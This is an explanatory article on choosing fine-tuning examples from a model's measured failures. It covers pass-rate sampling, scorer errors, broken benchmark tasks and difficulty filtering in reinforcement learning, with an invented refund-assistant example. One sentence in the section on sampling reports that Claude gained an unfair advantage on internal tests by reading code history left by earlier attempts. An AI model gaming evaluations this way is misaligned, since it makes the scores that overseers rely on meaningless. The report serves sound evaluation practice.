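# Choosing fine-tuning examples from a model's measured failures

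## What it means to build a curriculum from a model's failures

A large language model picks up most of its abilities by predicting the next word over huge collections of text. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a far smaller set of examples chosen to teach a particular skill or behavior, such as solving mathematics problems, reading contracts or refusing to help with a crime. A failure-based curriculum is a fine-tuning set whose contents, proportions or order depend on what the model got wrong when the developer tested it.

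The work runs in a loop:

1. Sample answers. The developer puts a collection of prompts to the target model, which is the model under test and also the one that the developer will fine-tune. Each prompt usually gets several answers, since a model seldom answers the same way every time.
2. Score the answers. The scorer is whatever decides if an answer is correct: a rule, a software test, a reference answer, a person or a second model acting as judge. The share of correct answers to one prompt is that prompt's pass rate.
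3. Choose or write training examples that bear on the mistakes.
4. Fine-tune the target model on them.
5. Measure again, then stop or start another round with the updated model.

Arithmetic provides a simple example of the loop. In *Teaching by Failure*, Vejendla (2025) started with a small transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models) that could add numbers of up to three digits. A script generated new sums, with longer numbers in later rounds, and Python computed the right answers. Vejendla added every sum the model got wrong to the training set, along with its correct answer, and kept the old examples so that the model would not forget them. The mix of added examples changed over the rounds without anyone planning it. In the first round, 65% of the mistakes involved a single carry. By the fourth, only 5% did, and half of the mistakes were miscellaneous slips such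 as a wrong digit.

On a measure of accuracy for sums longer than the original three digits, the model trained on new sums it had failed scored 0.61, while a model trained only on the original short sums scored 0.02. That gap overstates the benefit of selecting failures, because the second model never saw a long sum. A fairer comparison is with a model that also got newly generated sums, but random ones, which scored 0.09. Selecting failures therefore did help, at least for addition. When Vejendla moved to sorting news stories by topic, where no program can compute the right label, the failure-based curriculum scored 0.42, and a change to the network's architecture with no new data scored 0.51. These results all come from one 12-layer model, so they are better evidence that the method can work than of how much a large assistant would gain from it.

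The correct answer to a sum is easy to compute, and when a model gets one wrong, the mistake is fairly obvious. Step 3 is much more complicated for other kinds of task. *CurateEvo* (2026) studies agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, often by calling other software. A model reads each failed run and writes a list of "failed points", each of which must identify a concrete weakness and how the training data should change to address it. The instructions rule out entries like "the agent failed to solve the task".

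*Learning What to Fail On* (2026) automates the choosing as well. In its example task, the model decides how two sentences are related, such as whether the second follows from the first. A generator writes candidate sentences, and the method keeps only those the target model gets wrong. A panel of judging models then checks that the intended labels are correct. This check is easy to skip but probably shouldn't be, because a correct answer counts as a failure if the label is wrong. The method groups the remaining failures by type of mistake, and a selection policy chooses which groups to train on. After retraining, the policy is updated based on how well the model did on validation examples.

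A round of fine-tuning can make a model worse, so it is important to measure again afterwards. *Pioneer Agent* (2026), which describes an automated system for improving small models, reports that a first round on ARC, a set of school science questions, cut one model's accuracy from 91.7% to 87.8%. Later rounds raised it to 93.3%.

Sometimes the training set causes the mistakes. In *AutoSFT* (2026), the system traced errors in an instruction-following skill to 792 training examples that all shared one template. It replaced about 12% of the training text with 2,752 examples of varied wording and order, and the strict score for that skill rose from 39.02 to 73.78. In another run, the system went from 500 to 974 examples of a single template, and the score rose only from 23.78 to 25.00. The two changes were made in different runs, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that adding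 examples of a failed skill may help little if they all look alike.

### Fixed datasets and hand-made orderings

The usual alternative is a fixed dataset, which isn't adjusted to what the target model already knows, so some of it will be wasted on things the model can do. *Error-driven Data-efficient Large Multimodal Model Tuning* (Yao, Wang and Huang, 2024) gives an idea of how much. The researchers tested a model that handles images and text, used a second model to identify the missing skill behind each mistake, and retrieved examples that required those skills from a collection of about 1.55 million. Tuned on 100,000 retrieved examples, the model beat one tuned on 100,000 random examples on all seven tasks, and beat one tuned on the entire collection on five. On matching images to captions, the entire collection was clearly better (84.7% against 80.1%). On MM-Bench, a broad test of many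 skills, the retrieved examples left the model's score about where it had started (64.4% against 64.3%).

A fixed dataset can also lack an entire kind of case, and then more training on it won't help. *Learning When to Withdraw* (2026) compares two curricula for a purchasing agent, each with 3,000 scenarios. The first has no scenario in which an alternative route survives, and models trained on it show what the paper calls "survivor-blindness". The second has 534. A developer could read thousands of examples from the first curriculum and find nothing wrong with any of them. The gap only shows when someone tests the model on the missing kind of case.

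The word "curriculum" comes from a different practice, in which a person decides what is easy and teaches that first. *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) gave this practice its standard form, in which training weights favour easy examples at first, and the weight of harder ones then rises until the model is training on the full target set. In one experiment, a network learning to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart did best when it spent the first half of its training time on only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. In another, a language model began with text that used only the 5,000 most frequent English words, and each further pass added 5,000 more, up to 20,000. It ended slightly better than a model trained with the whole vocabulary from the start, with an average log rank for the correct next word of 2.78 against 2.83 (lower is better).

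In both cases the experimenters chose the ordering and the pace. They had reasonable intuitions about shapes and rare words, but it is much less clear what makes a question about a legal contract easy, or whether it is easy for a model for the same reasons as for a person. *Curriculum Learning by Transfer Learning* (Weinshall et al., 2018) uses another classifier to rank the examples when human ratings are unreliable or too expensive. That ranking still reflects difficulty for the other classifier, whereas a pass rate measures difficulty for the target model itself.

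Bengio and colleagues suggested that a learner should concentrate on examples near the frontier of its abilities, "neither too easy nor too hard", which is a reason to train on a model's failures. But in their small experiment, a simple classifier trained only on easy examples made fewer errors on new data than one trained on everything (16.3% against 17.1%). The hard examples were noise, points that even the best possible classifier would get wrong. Anyone who collects a model's failures will pick up examples like these along with the useful ones.

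### Where the idea came from

Training on mistakes is much older than language models. *Bootstrapping Face Detection with Hard Negative Examples* (2016) credits Sung and Poggio, who worked on face detection in the 1990s, with introducing hard negative mining. Nearly every patch of a photograph contains no face, and nearly all of those patches are easy to classify correctly. So the developer runs the detector, collects the patches it mistakes for faces, adds them to the training set as non-faces and trains again. By the time of *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (2016), most successful object detectors used some version of this method. That paper moved the selection into the training process, favoring the examples with the highest current error.

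Boosting, another technique of the 1990s, combines many weak classifiers into one by weighted vote. Each new weak classifier gives extra weight to the examples that the earlier ones got wrong. As Bengio and colleagues point out, boosting starts with equal weights on all examples and gradually shifts more weight to the hard ones, while a curriculum in the 2009 sense starts with the easy ones. A failure-based curriculum has more in common with boosting and hard negative mining than with the curriculum learning it is named after.

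A different line of work concerned what a wrong example should look like. For his MIT doctoral thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, Winston (1970) wrote a program that learned concepts from scenes of toy blocks. *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky and Papert, 1971) describes how it learned "arch". The program stored a description of one arch, a block resting on two uprights. It was then shown a scene in which the uprights touched, and it labelled this an arch too because it had nothing more similar in memory. When the teacher said this was wrong, the program compared the two descriptions, found the contact between the uprights, and added a rule against it. It then learned from a scene without the support relations that the uprights must hold up the top.

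These non-arches were near misses. Forty years later, Winston explained in *Lecture 15* of an MIT course that each taught something definite because it differed from the current model of an arch in exactly one kind of way, so it was clear which difference made it a non-arch. He also sorted a student's mistakes by where they fall relative to what the student knows. A slip on long-familiar material needs only a reminder, a mistake at the edge of current knowledge is worth teaching from, and a mistake on material far ahead can wait. This idea is similar to the frontier of 2009, and it is relevant whenever a developer has to decide which failures to use.

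### What a failure contributes to each kind of training

Step 4 of the loop said only "fine-tune". Developers mostly do this in three ways, and each takes something different from a wrong answer.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce the answers paired with a set of prompts. It raises the probability of each word in an answer, given the prompt and the words before it. A measured failure supplies a prompt for this training, but the model's wrong answer is not used. The correct answer must come from a person, a stronger model, or a lucky attempt by the target model.

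Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, a chosen (better) one and a rejected (worse) one. Hamdan and Yuret (2025) describe two methods in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* The older method first trains a separate reward function to imitate people's preferences, then trains the model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward function and trains the model directly on the pairs, widening the gap in probability between chosen and rejected answers relative to a frozen reference model. When the pairs are built from a model's measured failures, the failed answer is the rejected one.

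Some evidence suggests that this adds something SFT lacks. When Hamdan and Yuret fine-tuned a model on correct answers to school science questions, its accuracy rose from 60% to 66%, but the most tempting wrong answers barely became less likely. The model had learned little about what was wrong with those answers.

In reinforcement learning with a scored reward, the model makes several attempts at a prompt, the scorer gives each attempt a number (the reward), and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. This method doesn't supply written answers. A measured failure contributes a prompt worth more attempts, but the model must sometimes get that prompt right, since otherwise there is no success to reinforce.

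### An invented example

In this invented example, a shop wants an assistant to answer customers' questions about refunds from a document that the shop supplies with each question. Among other things, the document says that customers can return unopened goods within 30 days and opened goods within 14. The developer writes 900 prompts and samples eight answers to each, 7,200 in all. No answers are correct for 100 of the prompts, one is correct for another 100, and so on up to 100 prompts with all eight correct. The even spread is unrealistic, but it keeps the arithmetic easy.

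The overall score of 50% doesn't help much in deciding what to train on. The assistant answered 100 prompts correctly every time. It never produced a correct answer for another 100, so SFT on those needs answers from elsewhere, and reinforcement learning may have nothing to reward. Each of the remaining 700 prompts has at least one right and one wrong answer, which is enough to make a preference pair.

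The 900 prompts and their scorer make up a benchmark, which is a fixed set of prompts with a fixed way of scoring the answers. But the shop cares about all the questions customers might ask, in the proportions in which they ask them. A population of prompts like this is called a distribution. The benchmark is a sample from it, perhaps a lopsided one. If the developer wrote most of the 900 prompts about headphones, the failures will mostly be about headphones too, and so will the curriculum.

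That leaves the developer with three questions.

Some failures may not be fixable by fine-tuning, so part of building the curriculum is choosing which ones to train on. *Pioneer Agent* reports that 89% of one small model's mistakes on trivia questions involved facts it did not know, and concludes that more fine-tuning data could not fix them in a model of that size. Other apparent failures may be errors in the developers' own answer key.

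The rejected answer in a pair could be gibberish, or it could be a near miss, which resembles a correct answer but fails on one identifiable point. Suppose a customer asks whether they can return headphones they opened 20 days ago, and the correct answer is no. A polite, well-organised reply that applies the 30-day rule for unopened goods would be a near miss.

A higher score after training doesn't necessarily mean that the behaviour has been repaired. If the assistant now gets 80% on the same 900 prompts, it may have learned to check whether the goods are open before it picks a deadline. Or it may have overfitted, learning to say no whenever a prompt mentions headphones. The developer may not be able to tell which happened from the same 900 prompts that produced the curriculum.

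## Measuring what the model gets wrong

The shop's developer now has 7,200 scored answers, and the scorer marked half of them wrong. Not all of those 3,600 answers need fixing. Some are probably correct answers that were scored incorrectly, and others are chance failures on prompts that the assistant usually gets right. Training on the chance failures wastes effort, and training on the incorrectly scored answers can teach the assistant to stop giving correct ones.

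### Prompts, samples and temperature

Good prompts often come from problems users have already had. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, which a team can find in its bug tracker or support queue. For the shop, this would probably correct the excess of headphones, but it would also add a new bias, because people mostly complain about serious problems.

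Each prompt needs a definite right answer. Anthropic's test is whether two experts would independently reach the same verdict on a response. If a customer asks about returning "the item" and neither the question nor the document makes clear whether it has been opened, the experts may well disagree, and the scorer's verdict won't mean much.

The prompts should also cover both sides of a rule. When Anthropic tested web search in Claude, it included questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. A team that tests only the first kind may end up with a model that searches for almost everything. The shop has the same problem if "no" is the correct answer to nearly all of its prompts.

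A language model picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable word, so eight samples would be nearly identical. A very high temperature produces mistakes that no customer would see. The safest choice is the temperature the finished assistant will run at. It has to stay fixed in later measurements, since otherwise a change of setting can look like a change in the model.

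The samples also shouldn't influence one another. On some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the history of code changes left by earlier attempts at the same task.

A prompt's measured pass rate becomes more reliable with more samples. If the true pass rate (the one that endless sampling would give) is p, a rate measured from n samples is typically off by about √(p(1 − p)/n). When p is 50%, that error is 18 percentage points with eight samples and 6 with 64, but taking 64 samples for each of 900 prompts means generating and scoring 57,600 answers. With eight samples per prompt, the overall score is off by only about half a point, because random errors average out across the prompts. Eight samples per prompt are therefore plenty for judging the assistant as a whole, but not many for judging individual prompts, which a failure-based curriculum has to do.

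### Why the worst prompts improve without training

The 100 prompts that the assistant got wrong on all eight attempts have a measured pass rate of 0%, but their true pass rate is probably higher. The developer selected them because they had the worst results, and some of those failures were probably due to bad luck.

How much higher depends on the true pass rates of all 900 prompts. Suppose these spread evenly between 0% and 100%. This fits the invented results, since an even spread of true rates would put about 100 prompts at each count from zero to eight. A prompt with a true pass rate of p fails eight times in a row with probability (1 − p)^8. To get the expected pass rate of such a prompt, weight every possible p by that probability and take the average, with both integrals running from 0 to 1:

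∫ p(1 − p)^8 dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^8 dp = (1/90) ÷ (1/9) = 1/10

A prompt with k correct answers out of n has an expected pass rate of (k + 1)/(n + 2). For a prompt with no correct answers out of 8, this is (0 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 10%.

Even with no training, the assistant will score about 10% on fresh samples for the 100 worst prompts. It will answer about 47 of them correctly at least once in the next eight tries at each, even though it had seemed unable to answer them.

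This is regression to the mean, and it is easy to mistake for improvement. Say the developer fine-tunes the assistant, tests it again on these 100 prompts and gets 22%. That looks like a gain of 22 points over the original 0%, but 10 of those points would have appeared without fine-tuning. Similarly, the 100 prompts with eight correct answers out of eight will fall to about 90% on a retest, which can look like damage from fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, the average over all 900 prompts stays at 50%.

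The effect is larger with fewer samples. With one answer per prompt, a failed prompt has an expected pass rate of (0 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 33%. After 64 failures in 64 answers, the expected rate is 1.5%. The effect is smaller if the assistant gets most prompts nearly always right or nearly always wrong, because luck then has less influence on which prompts look worst. For one standard U-shaped distribution of true pass rates, the expected rate after eight failures in eight answers is 5.6%.

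The cure is cheap. The developer can use the original eight samples only to choose the prompts, then draw eight new ones from the untrained model and treat those as the "before" score. For the 100 worst prompts, this costs 800 extra answers. Alternatively, the developer can run an untrained control arm, which means putting the original model through the second test alongside the fine-tuned one, with the same prompts, temperature and scorer. Either way, the 22% now stands against 10%, and the gain is 12 points. The control arm has the further advantage of exposing any change in the scorer or the software between the two tests. (Whether the assistant has learned anything beyond these 100 prompts is another matter, and needs separate test data.)

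*Pioneer Agent* applies a similar check to whole types of mistake. Before the system builds any training data, it writes new inputs meant to trigger each suspected weakness and runs the deployed model on them. For example, if the model seems to confuse two labels, the system generates borderline cases between them. A suspected weakness that was only sampling noise should mostly disappear in this test.

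### What each kind of scorer gets wrong

A scorer can reject a correct answer, which adds a false failure to the record, or accept a wrong answer, which leaves a real failure out. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of scorers used in reinforcement learning and found that which error a scorer tends to make depends on what it checks and who built it.

Exact rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers. A typical rule extracts the final answer, standardises its notation and compares it with a reference answer, so it may reject "180 minutes" when the reference is "3 hours". Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule-based scorers for mathematics. Over 99% of the answers the scorers accepted were correct, but on average they rejected 14% of correct answers. They did worse on harder problems and on answers from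 stronger models, and on general science questions they rejected more than 40% of correct answers. *TinyV* (2025) traces most such rejections to ordinary words in the response or the reference answer.

A 14% error rate distorts a failure record more when the model is more accurate. Suppose a model answers correctly a share a of the time, and a rule rejects a share f of its correct answers and accepts no wrong ones. As shares of all answers, real failures are then 1 − a and false failures are af, so the false share of recorded failures is af/(1 − a + af). With f at 14%, about 12% of the recorded failures are false for a model that is right half the time. For a model that is right 90% of the time, about 56% are false, so most of the fine-tuning examples chosen from its recorded failures would be ones it had answered correctly.

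Judging models more often err by accepting wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compares a rule with a judging model on 500 mathematics problems. The rule rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. It rejected 0.028672, for example, because the answer key gave the same number as a fraction, 448/15625. The judging model rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones. The judge's errors are arguably worse for building a curriculum. A developer who reads through the failures will find the rule's false rejections, but the 168 missing failures are among the passes, where there is less reason to look.

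Stronger judges can do better than this, but adding more of them helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges gave about as much information as two independent ones. Anthropic suggests comparing a judge's verdicts with those of human experts, letting it answer "Unknown" when it has too little information, and using a separate judge for each quality that matters. The shop could have one judge check the deadline and another the tone.

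A wrong program can pass its software tests if nobody wrote a test for the case where it breaks. When researchers expanded the tests of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, 80-fold, measured pass rates fell by up to 28.9%. But added tests can also reject correct programs. On MBPP, another set of programming problems, Gupta and Joshi report that only about half of the programs that passed the original tests and failed an extended set were wrong. In another study they cite, a language model wrote tests to cover missing cases, and 61.9% of the time the tests were defective and rejected even the reference solution.

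Reference answers can be wrong, and a rule or judge that relies on them can't correct for that. Gupta and Joshi report that wrong references affect 11% of HumanEval solutions. One study in their survey collected a model's supposedly wrong answers to use as bad labels, but 16.4% were correct and had been marked wrong because the reference was incomplete or the comparison failed.

Rules are nearly always right when they accept an answer, so Huang and colleagues had a judging model check only the answers that a rule rejected. This identified about 3 percentage points more of the correct answers, while over 98% of accepted answers were still correct. The method suits a failure-based curriculum well, because all of the extra checking goes to answers that would otherwise enter the training set as failures. It can't catch wrong answers that a weak set of tests has accepted.

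### Why failure sets collect broken items

Drawing fresh samples filters out prompts that the assistant failed by chance, but not prompts that are broken, for instance because the answer key is wrong. The assistant keeps failing these however often it tries, so they stay in the failure set while other prompts leave it.

Suppose 20 of the shop's 900 prompts have a wrong answer key, so the scorer always rejects the correct answer, and the other 880 have evenly spread pass rates as before. After eight samples per prompt, about 98 of the sound prompts and all 20 broken ones have no answers marked correct. The broken prompts make up 2% of the full set but 17% of this failure set. If the developer draws 64 samples per prompt instead, only about 14 sound prompts still have no answers marked correct, so the broken share rises to 60% and the failure set becomes worse to train on, even though the pass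 rates are measured more accurately.

Anthropic regards a 0% pass rate over many attempts by a frontier model as most often the sign of a broken task. One of its models, Opus 4.5, at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research. A researcher then found several faults, including a scorer that rejected "96.12" because the listed answer was "96.124991…". After the team fixed these and gave the model a less restrictive software setup, it scored 95%. The team made both changes at once, so it isn't clear how much of the rise came from the scoring fixes.

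Scorers also make more mistakes on hard prompts. Gupta and Joshi describe a judging model that, without reference answers, rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter.

The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Each gives a model a real bug report or feature request from an open-source project and scores its code with hidden tests. OpenAI had created the set in 2024 by having three software engineers review each candidate problem, precisely to weed out unfair ones. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published that February, the company went back to the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every issue that they raised.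 At least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. (That this is so close to the 60% in the invented shop is a coincidence.)

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and required details that the task description never mentioned. One set of tests imported a function called get_annotation, so any solution that gave the function another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One task described a single bug in a function for finding modular roots, but its tests came from a code change that had fixed three bugs. Models often fixed the described bug and then failed on the other two. Another 5.1% of the problems had other faults.

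OpenAI audited only problems that o3 struggled with, so 59.4% is not the flaw rate of the whole benchmark. The audit found 82 flawed problems, or about 16% of the 500 if all the others are sound. But a failure-based curriculum would collect the problems that a model struggles with, and a developer who trained on them would, in many cases, be teaching the model to guess function names.

Replacing the benchmark did not solve the problem. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro, but it withdrew the recommendation later that year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some of these have tests so thin that incomplete fixes can pass. An independent audit, described in the online post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%. That figure excludes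 tasks that are too easy to pass, which may explain part of the difference.

The shop can check its own model's failures with much less work. Reading 100 short questions alongside a returns policy takes perhaps a day, and the developer should do it before writing any training examples.

### Repeated answers and low confidence

Scoring every answer properly takes a lot of work. An easier way to find some errors is to ask the model the same question several times and check whether its answers differ. If the assistant gives eight different deadlines in eight samples, at least seven of them must be wrong. But agreement among the answers doesn't show that they are right, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

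Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often this happens. For each question a model got wrong at temperature 0, they sampled 15 more answers at temperature 0.5. They counted the mistake as a self-consistent error if all 16 answers meant the same thing. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

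A method that looks for disagreement between samples can't find self-consistent errors, which the model repeats from sample to sample. On science questions answered by a model with 8 billion parameters, one such method scored 0.88 at separating inconsistent errors from correct answers, but only 0.46 for self-consistent errors, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A second model is more useful for finding these errors. A larger model from another family consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where one 14-billion-parameter model made self-consistent errors.

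Low confidence is another easy-to-measure sign of error. For the news-sorting task, Vejendla describes looking for long articles on which the model was unsure of its prediction. The experiment used a slightly different test, flagging an article if it was among the longest quarter and the model gave the correct label a probability below 0.5. Vejendla checked 200 flagged articles by hand and found that the model had got 178 of them wrong, a precision of 89%.

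This shows that most of the flagged cases were real mistakes. It doesn't measure recall, the share of all the model's mistakes that the method flags. Nobody checked the unflagged articles, and the method can't flag any mistake on the shorter three quarters of the collection. A curriculum built this way could consist mostly of real mistakes and still miss most of what the model gets wrong. To estimate recall, Vejendla would have needed to check a random sample of unflagged articles too.

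Using a proxy here is also a little odd, because the test requires the correct label to look up its probability, and anyone who has that label can compare it with the model's prediction directly. A version that used only the model's confidence in its own answer would work without labels, but it would miss confident mistakes.

### What to record for each failure

A failed prompt and a wrong answer are not enough to settle later whether the model, the scorer or the prompt was at fault. For the question about headphones opened 20 days ago, a usable record might look like this:

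| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The customer's full question, the returns document, and where the question came from |
| All samples | All eight answers, including the correct ones, and the temperature |
| Score | 2 of 8 correct |
| Scorer's reason | "Applies the 30-day limit for unopened goods"; the scorer's version and settings |
| Model version | The exact version of the assistant that gave the answers |
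| Suspected cause | The assistant does not check whether the goods are open |

The scorer's settings can greatly affect the measured failure rate. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics scorers scored the same rewritten answers, all equivalent to the reference. The strictest configuration accepted 53.8% of them and the most lenient 95.2%. A developer who changes a setting between rounds could easily mistake the resulting change in score for progress.

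The model version matters partly because a scorer's error rate depends on which model's answers it scores. In another study from the same survey, a judging model caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. The developer should therefore check a sample of the scorer's verdicts by hand again after each round of fine-tuning.

The suspected cause is a guess at this stage, but it determines what happens to the failure next. *Pioneer Agent* groups failures by cause and labels each group as either fixable by training or external. External causes include badly designed prompts and ambiguous inputs. If the shop's document had contradicted itself about opened goods, someone would need to correct it before adding the headphones question to the training set.

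## Choosing prompts by how often the model fails

Once the broken prompts are gone, the shop's developer could train on every prompt the assistant ever gets wrong, but many developers choose prompts by pass rate. The assistant has little left to learn from a prompt it answers correctly 95% of the time, and one it never gets right may be too hard to learn from. The case for choosing prompts with intermediate pass rates is strongest in reinforcement learning, where training on a prompt the model always or never gets right can leave it unchanged.

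### Why the middle carries the most signal

A widely used method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, often eight or 16, and the scorer gives each answer a reward r, which is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (r − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

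Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the answers and the compute used to generate them is wasted.

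For a prompt with a true pass rate of p, the chance that a group of eight answers is all right or all wrong is p^8 + (1 − p)^8. This is 0.8% when p is 50%, 10% when p is 25% or 75%, and 43% when p is 10% or 90%.

Mixed groups also differ in how useful they are. If p is the probability of a correct answer, a reward of 0 or 1 has variance p − p², or p(1 − p), because the reward equals its own square. The variance is zero at both extremes and peaks at 0.25 when p is 50%. It matters for learning because it also determines how fast p can change. If training on a prompt changes only z, the log-odds of a correct answer, then p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), the same as the variance. Training that follows this slope changes z in proportion to it, so the change is almost three times as large at 50% as at 10% (0.25 against 0.09).

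GRPO's division by the standard deviation weakens this preference, because it enlarges the advantages in groups where most answers are correct or most are wrong. In the same simplified model, a group with a share q of correct answers pushes z in proportion to √(q(1 − q)). Averaged over groups of eight, the push at p = 50% is about 2.2 times the push at p = 10%, compared with about 2.8 times under p(1 − p).

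The shop's developer might keep only the prompts with measured pass rates from 25% to 75%, or two to six correct answers out of eight. That leaves 500 of the 900. If the true pass rates are spread evenly, as before, about 22% of the full set would produce uniform groups in the next round of eight answers, but only 8% of the 500 would. The 8% would be lower if pass rates measured from eight answers were less noisy. The 25% minimum also removes any prompt whose answer key is so wrong that the scorer rejects every answer.

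### Filtering while the model trains

The developer measured those pass rates once, before training. Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, measure them again at every training step, using the answers that GRPO has to generate anyway. One step works like this:

1. Take the problem that training has visited least often so far.
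2. Have the current model write 16 answers, and score them.
3. Keep the problem and its answers if the pass rate falls inside the band. Otherwise discard both.
4. Repeat until the batch holds 16 problems.
5. Compute the advantages and update the model.

Step 4 keeps the batch the same size however many problems the filter rejects. Without it, some updates would use only a few problems, which can make training unstable.

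Bae and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for the middle. They assume that training maximises the reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for drifting away from the initial model. The best possible model under that objective has a known formula, so for each prompt one can calculate how far it is from the initial model. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

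D = log(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β

If D is zero, the initial model is already as good as it can get on that prompt. This happens when p is 1, and also when p is 0, because training then has no correct answers to amplify. For p between 0 and 1, their proposition gives a lower bound on D of p(1 − p)/(2β²), which is largest when p is 50%.

The proposition isn't quite right, because D can be smaller than the claimed minimum. With p at 50% and β at 1, D is 0.120 and the claimed minimum is 0.125. The gap is much larger with β at 0.1, where D is 4.3 and the claimed minimum is 12.5. The expression is a good approximation only when β is large.

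The experiments don't depend on the proposition. Bae and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems and averaged its accuracy over five benchmarks:

| Problems kept | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 20.2% |
| All | 26.3% |
| All except uniform groups | 27.3% |
| Pass rate 10–90% | 28.4% |
| Pass rate 20–80% | 29.8% |
| Pass rate 30–70% | 30.1% |
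| Pass rate 40–60% | 29.9% |

The average rose steadily as the band narrowed to 30–70%, as the theory predicts. Filters that removed only easy problems or only hard ones all did worse than no filter, with averages from 23.8% to 25.9%.

These gains are smaller than the paper's headline figure of up to 12 points, which is the gain on one benchmark over a 7-billion-parameter model that had no reinforcement learning. Compared with the same model trained with ordinary GRPO, the filter's average gain was 2.2 points (41.8% against 39.6%). The results also show signs of noise, because the average fell by 1.4 points when one filter removed only the problems for which the model produced no correct answers, which give no accuracy signal. The study's extra rewards for format and language might explain some of that drop, but differences of about a point probably shouldn't be taken too seriously.

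A narrow band also requires more sampling. The 40–60% filter matched ordinary GRPO's best result with less than half as many updates, but it rejected so many problems that filling each batch could take a long time, and training took longer overall. In the shop, only the 100 prompts with exactly four correct answers fall between 40% and 60%. The developer would have to sample nine prompts for every one kept, compared with 1.8 for the 25–75% band.

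Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, allowed each method to generate the same total amount of text, including any it later discarded. With this limit, a filter that discards uniform groups after generating them ended 1.8 points behind GRPO with no filter.

### Predicting pass rates, and why old ones go stale

A developer can avoid most of this computation by predicting which prompts will fall in the band before generating any answers. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompt Difficulty Be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning*, keep running counts of each prompt's correct and wrong answers, both starting at 1. These counts define a probability distribution over the prompt's true pass rate. At each step, the method draws one random value from each candidate prompt's distribution and trains on the prompts whose draws are closest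 to 50%. Because the draws are random, a prompt with few recorded answers can still be selected after an unlucky start.

For example, the assistant answered the shop's question about opened headphones correctly twice in eight tries, so the counts become 3 and 7, and the estimated pass rate is 30%. If it gets six out of eight right the next time this prompt comes up, simply adding the new results would give 9 and 9, or 50%. But the assistant will have changed since the first eight answers, so Qu and colleagues can discount old evidence. With a discount of one half, the counts become 8 and 6, and the estimate is 57%.

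The predictive method worked nearly as well as measuring. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on randomly chosen problems brought its average over five mathematics benchmarks to 48.6%. Generating extra answers and discarding the uniform groups brought it to 52.0%, but required 2.9 million answers. The predictive method reached 51.8% with 737,000 answers, the same number as random choice.

Updating the pass-rate estimates during training was essential. Qu and colleagues also tried measuring each pass rate only once, before training. The model did reasonably well early on but lost accuracy later, as the estimates stopped matching what it could do.

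Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Train at the Moving Edge*, found the same problem with a different measure. They estimated each prompt's usefulness from the size of the model update it produced, and many prompts moved between the high, low and zero usefulness groups from step 500 to step 1,000. The most useful prompts had middling pass rates and left the model uncertain about which words to write next. Across five models, filtering prompts in advance gave average scores 1.2 to 9.4 points lower than a method that kept updating its record of recent rewards, with about the same number of generated answers.

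Their own method uses past rewards and uncertainty to make a rough selection, then runs each remaining prompt through the current model once, without generating an answer. It keeps the half whose wording is least predictable to the model. The check added 0.82 seconds to each training step, under 0.4% of the total. Unpredictable wording is only an indirect sign that a prompt is still worth training on, but it is measured on the current model.

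The shop's list of 500 prompts will go out of date quickly. A prompt with a 70% pass rate today may be at 95% after one round of training, and some prompts the assistant never solved may have become solvable. If the developer can't update the pass rates during training, the next best option is to measure all 900 prompts again between rounds.

### Tests of where the band should sit

Qu and colleagues directly compared target pass rates of 30%, 50% and 70% on Countdown, a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a specified number. The 50% target gave the best results. The 70% target filled batches with prompts that the model always solved, and the 30% target brought in too many that it never solved. They tested only one game and one 3-billion-parameter model, so the result is weak evidence of exactly where the best target lies on other tasks.

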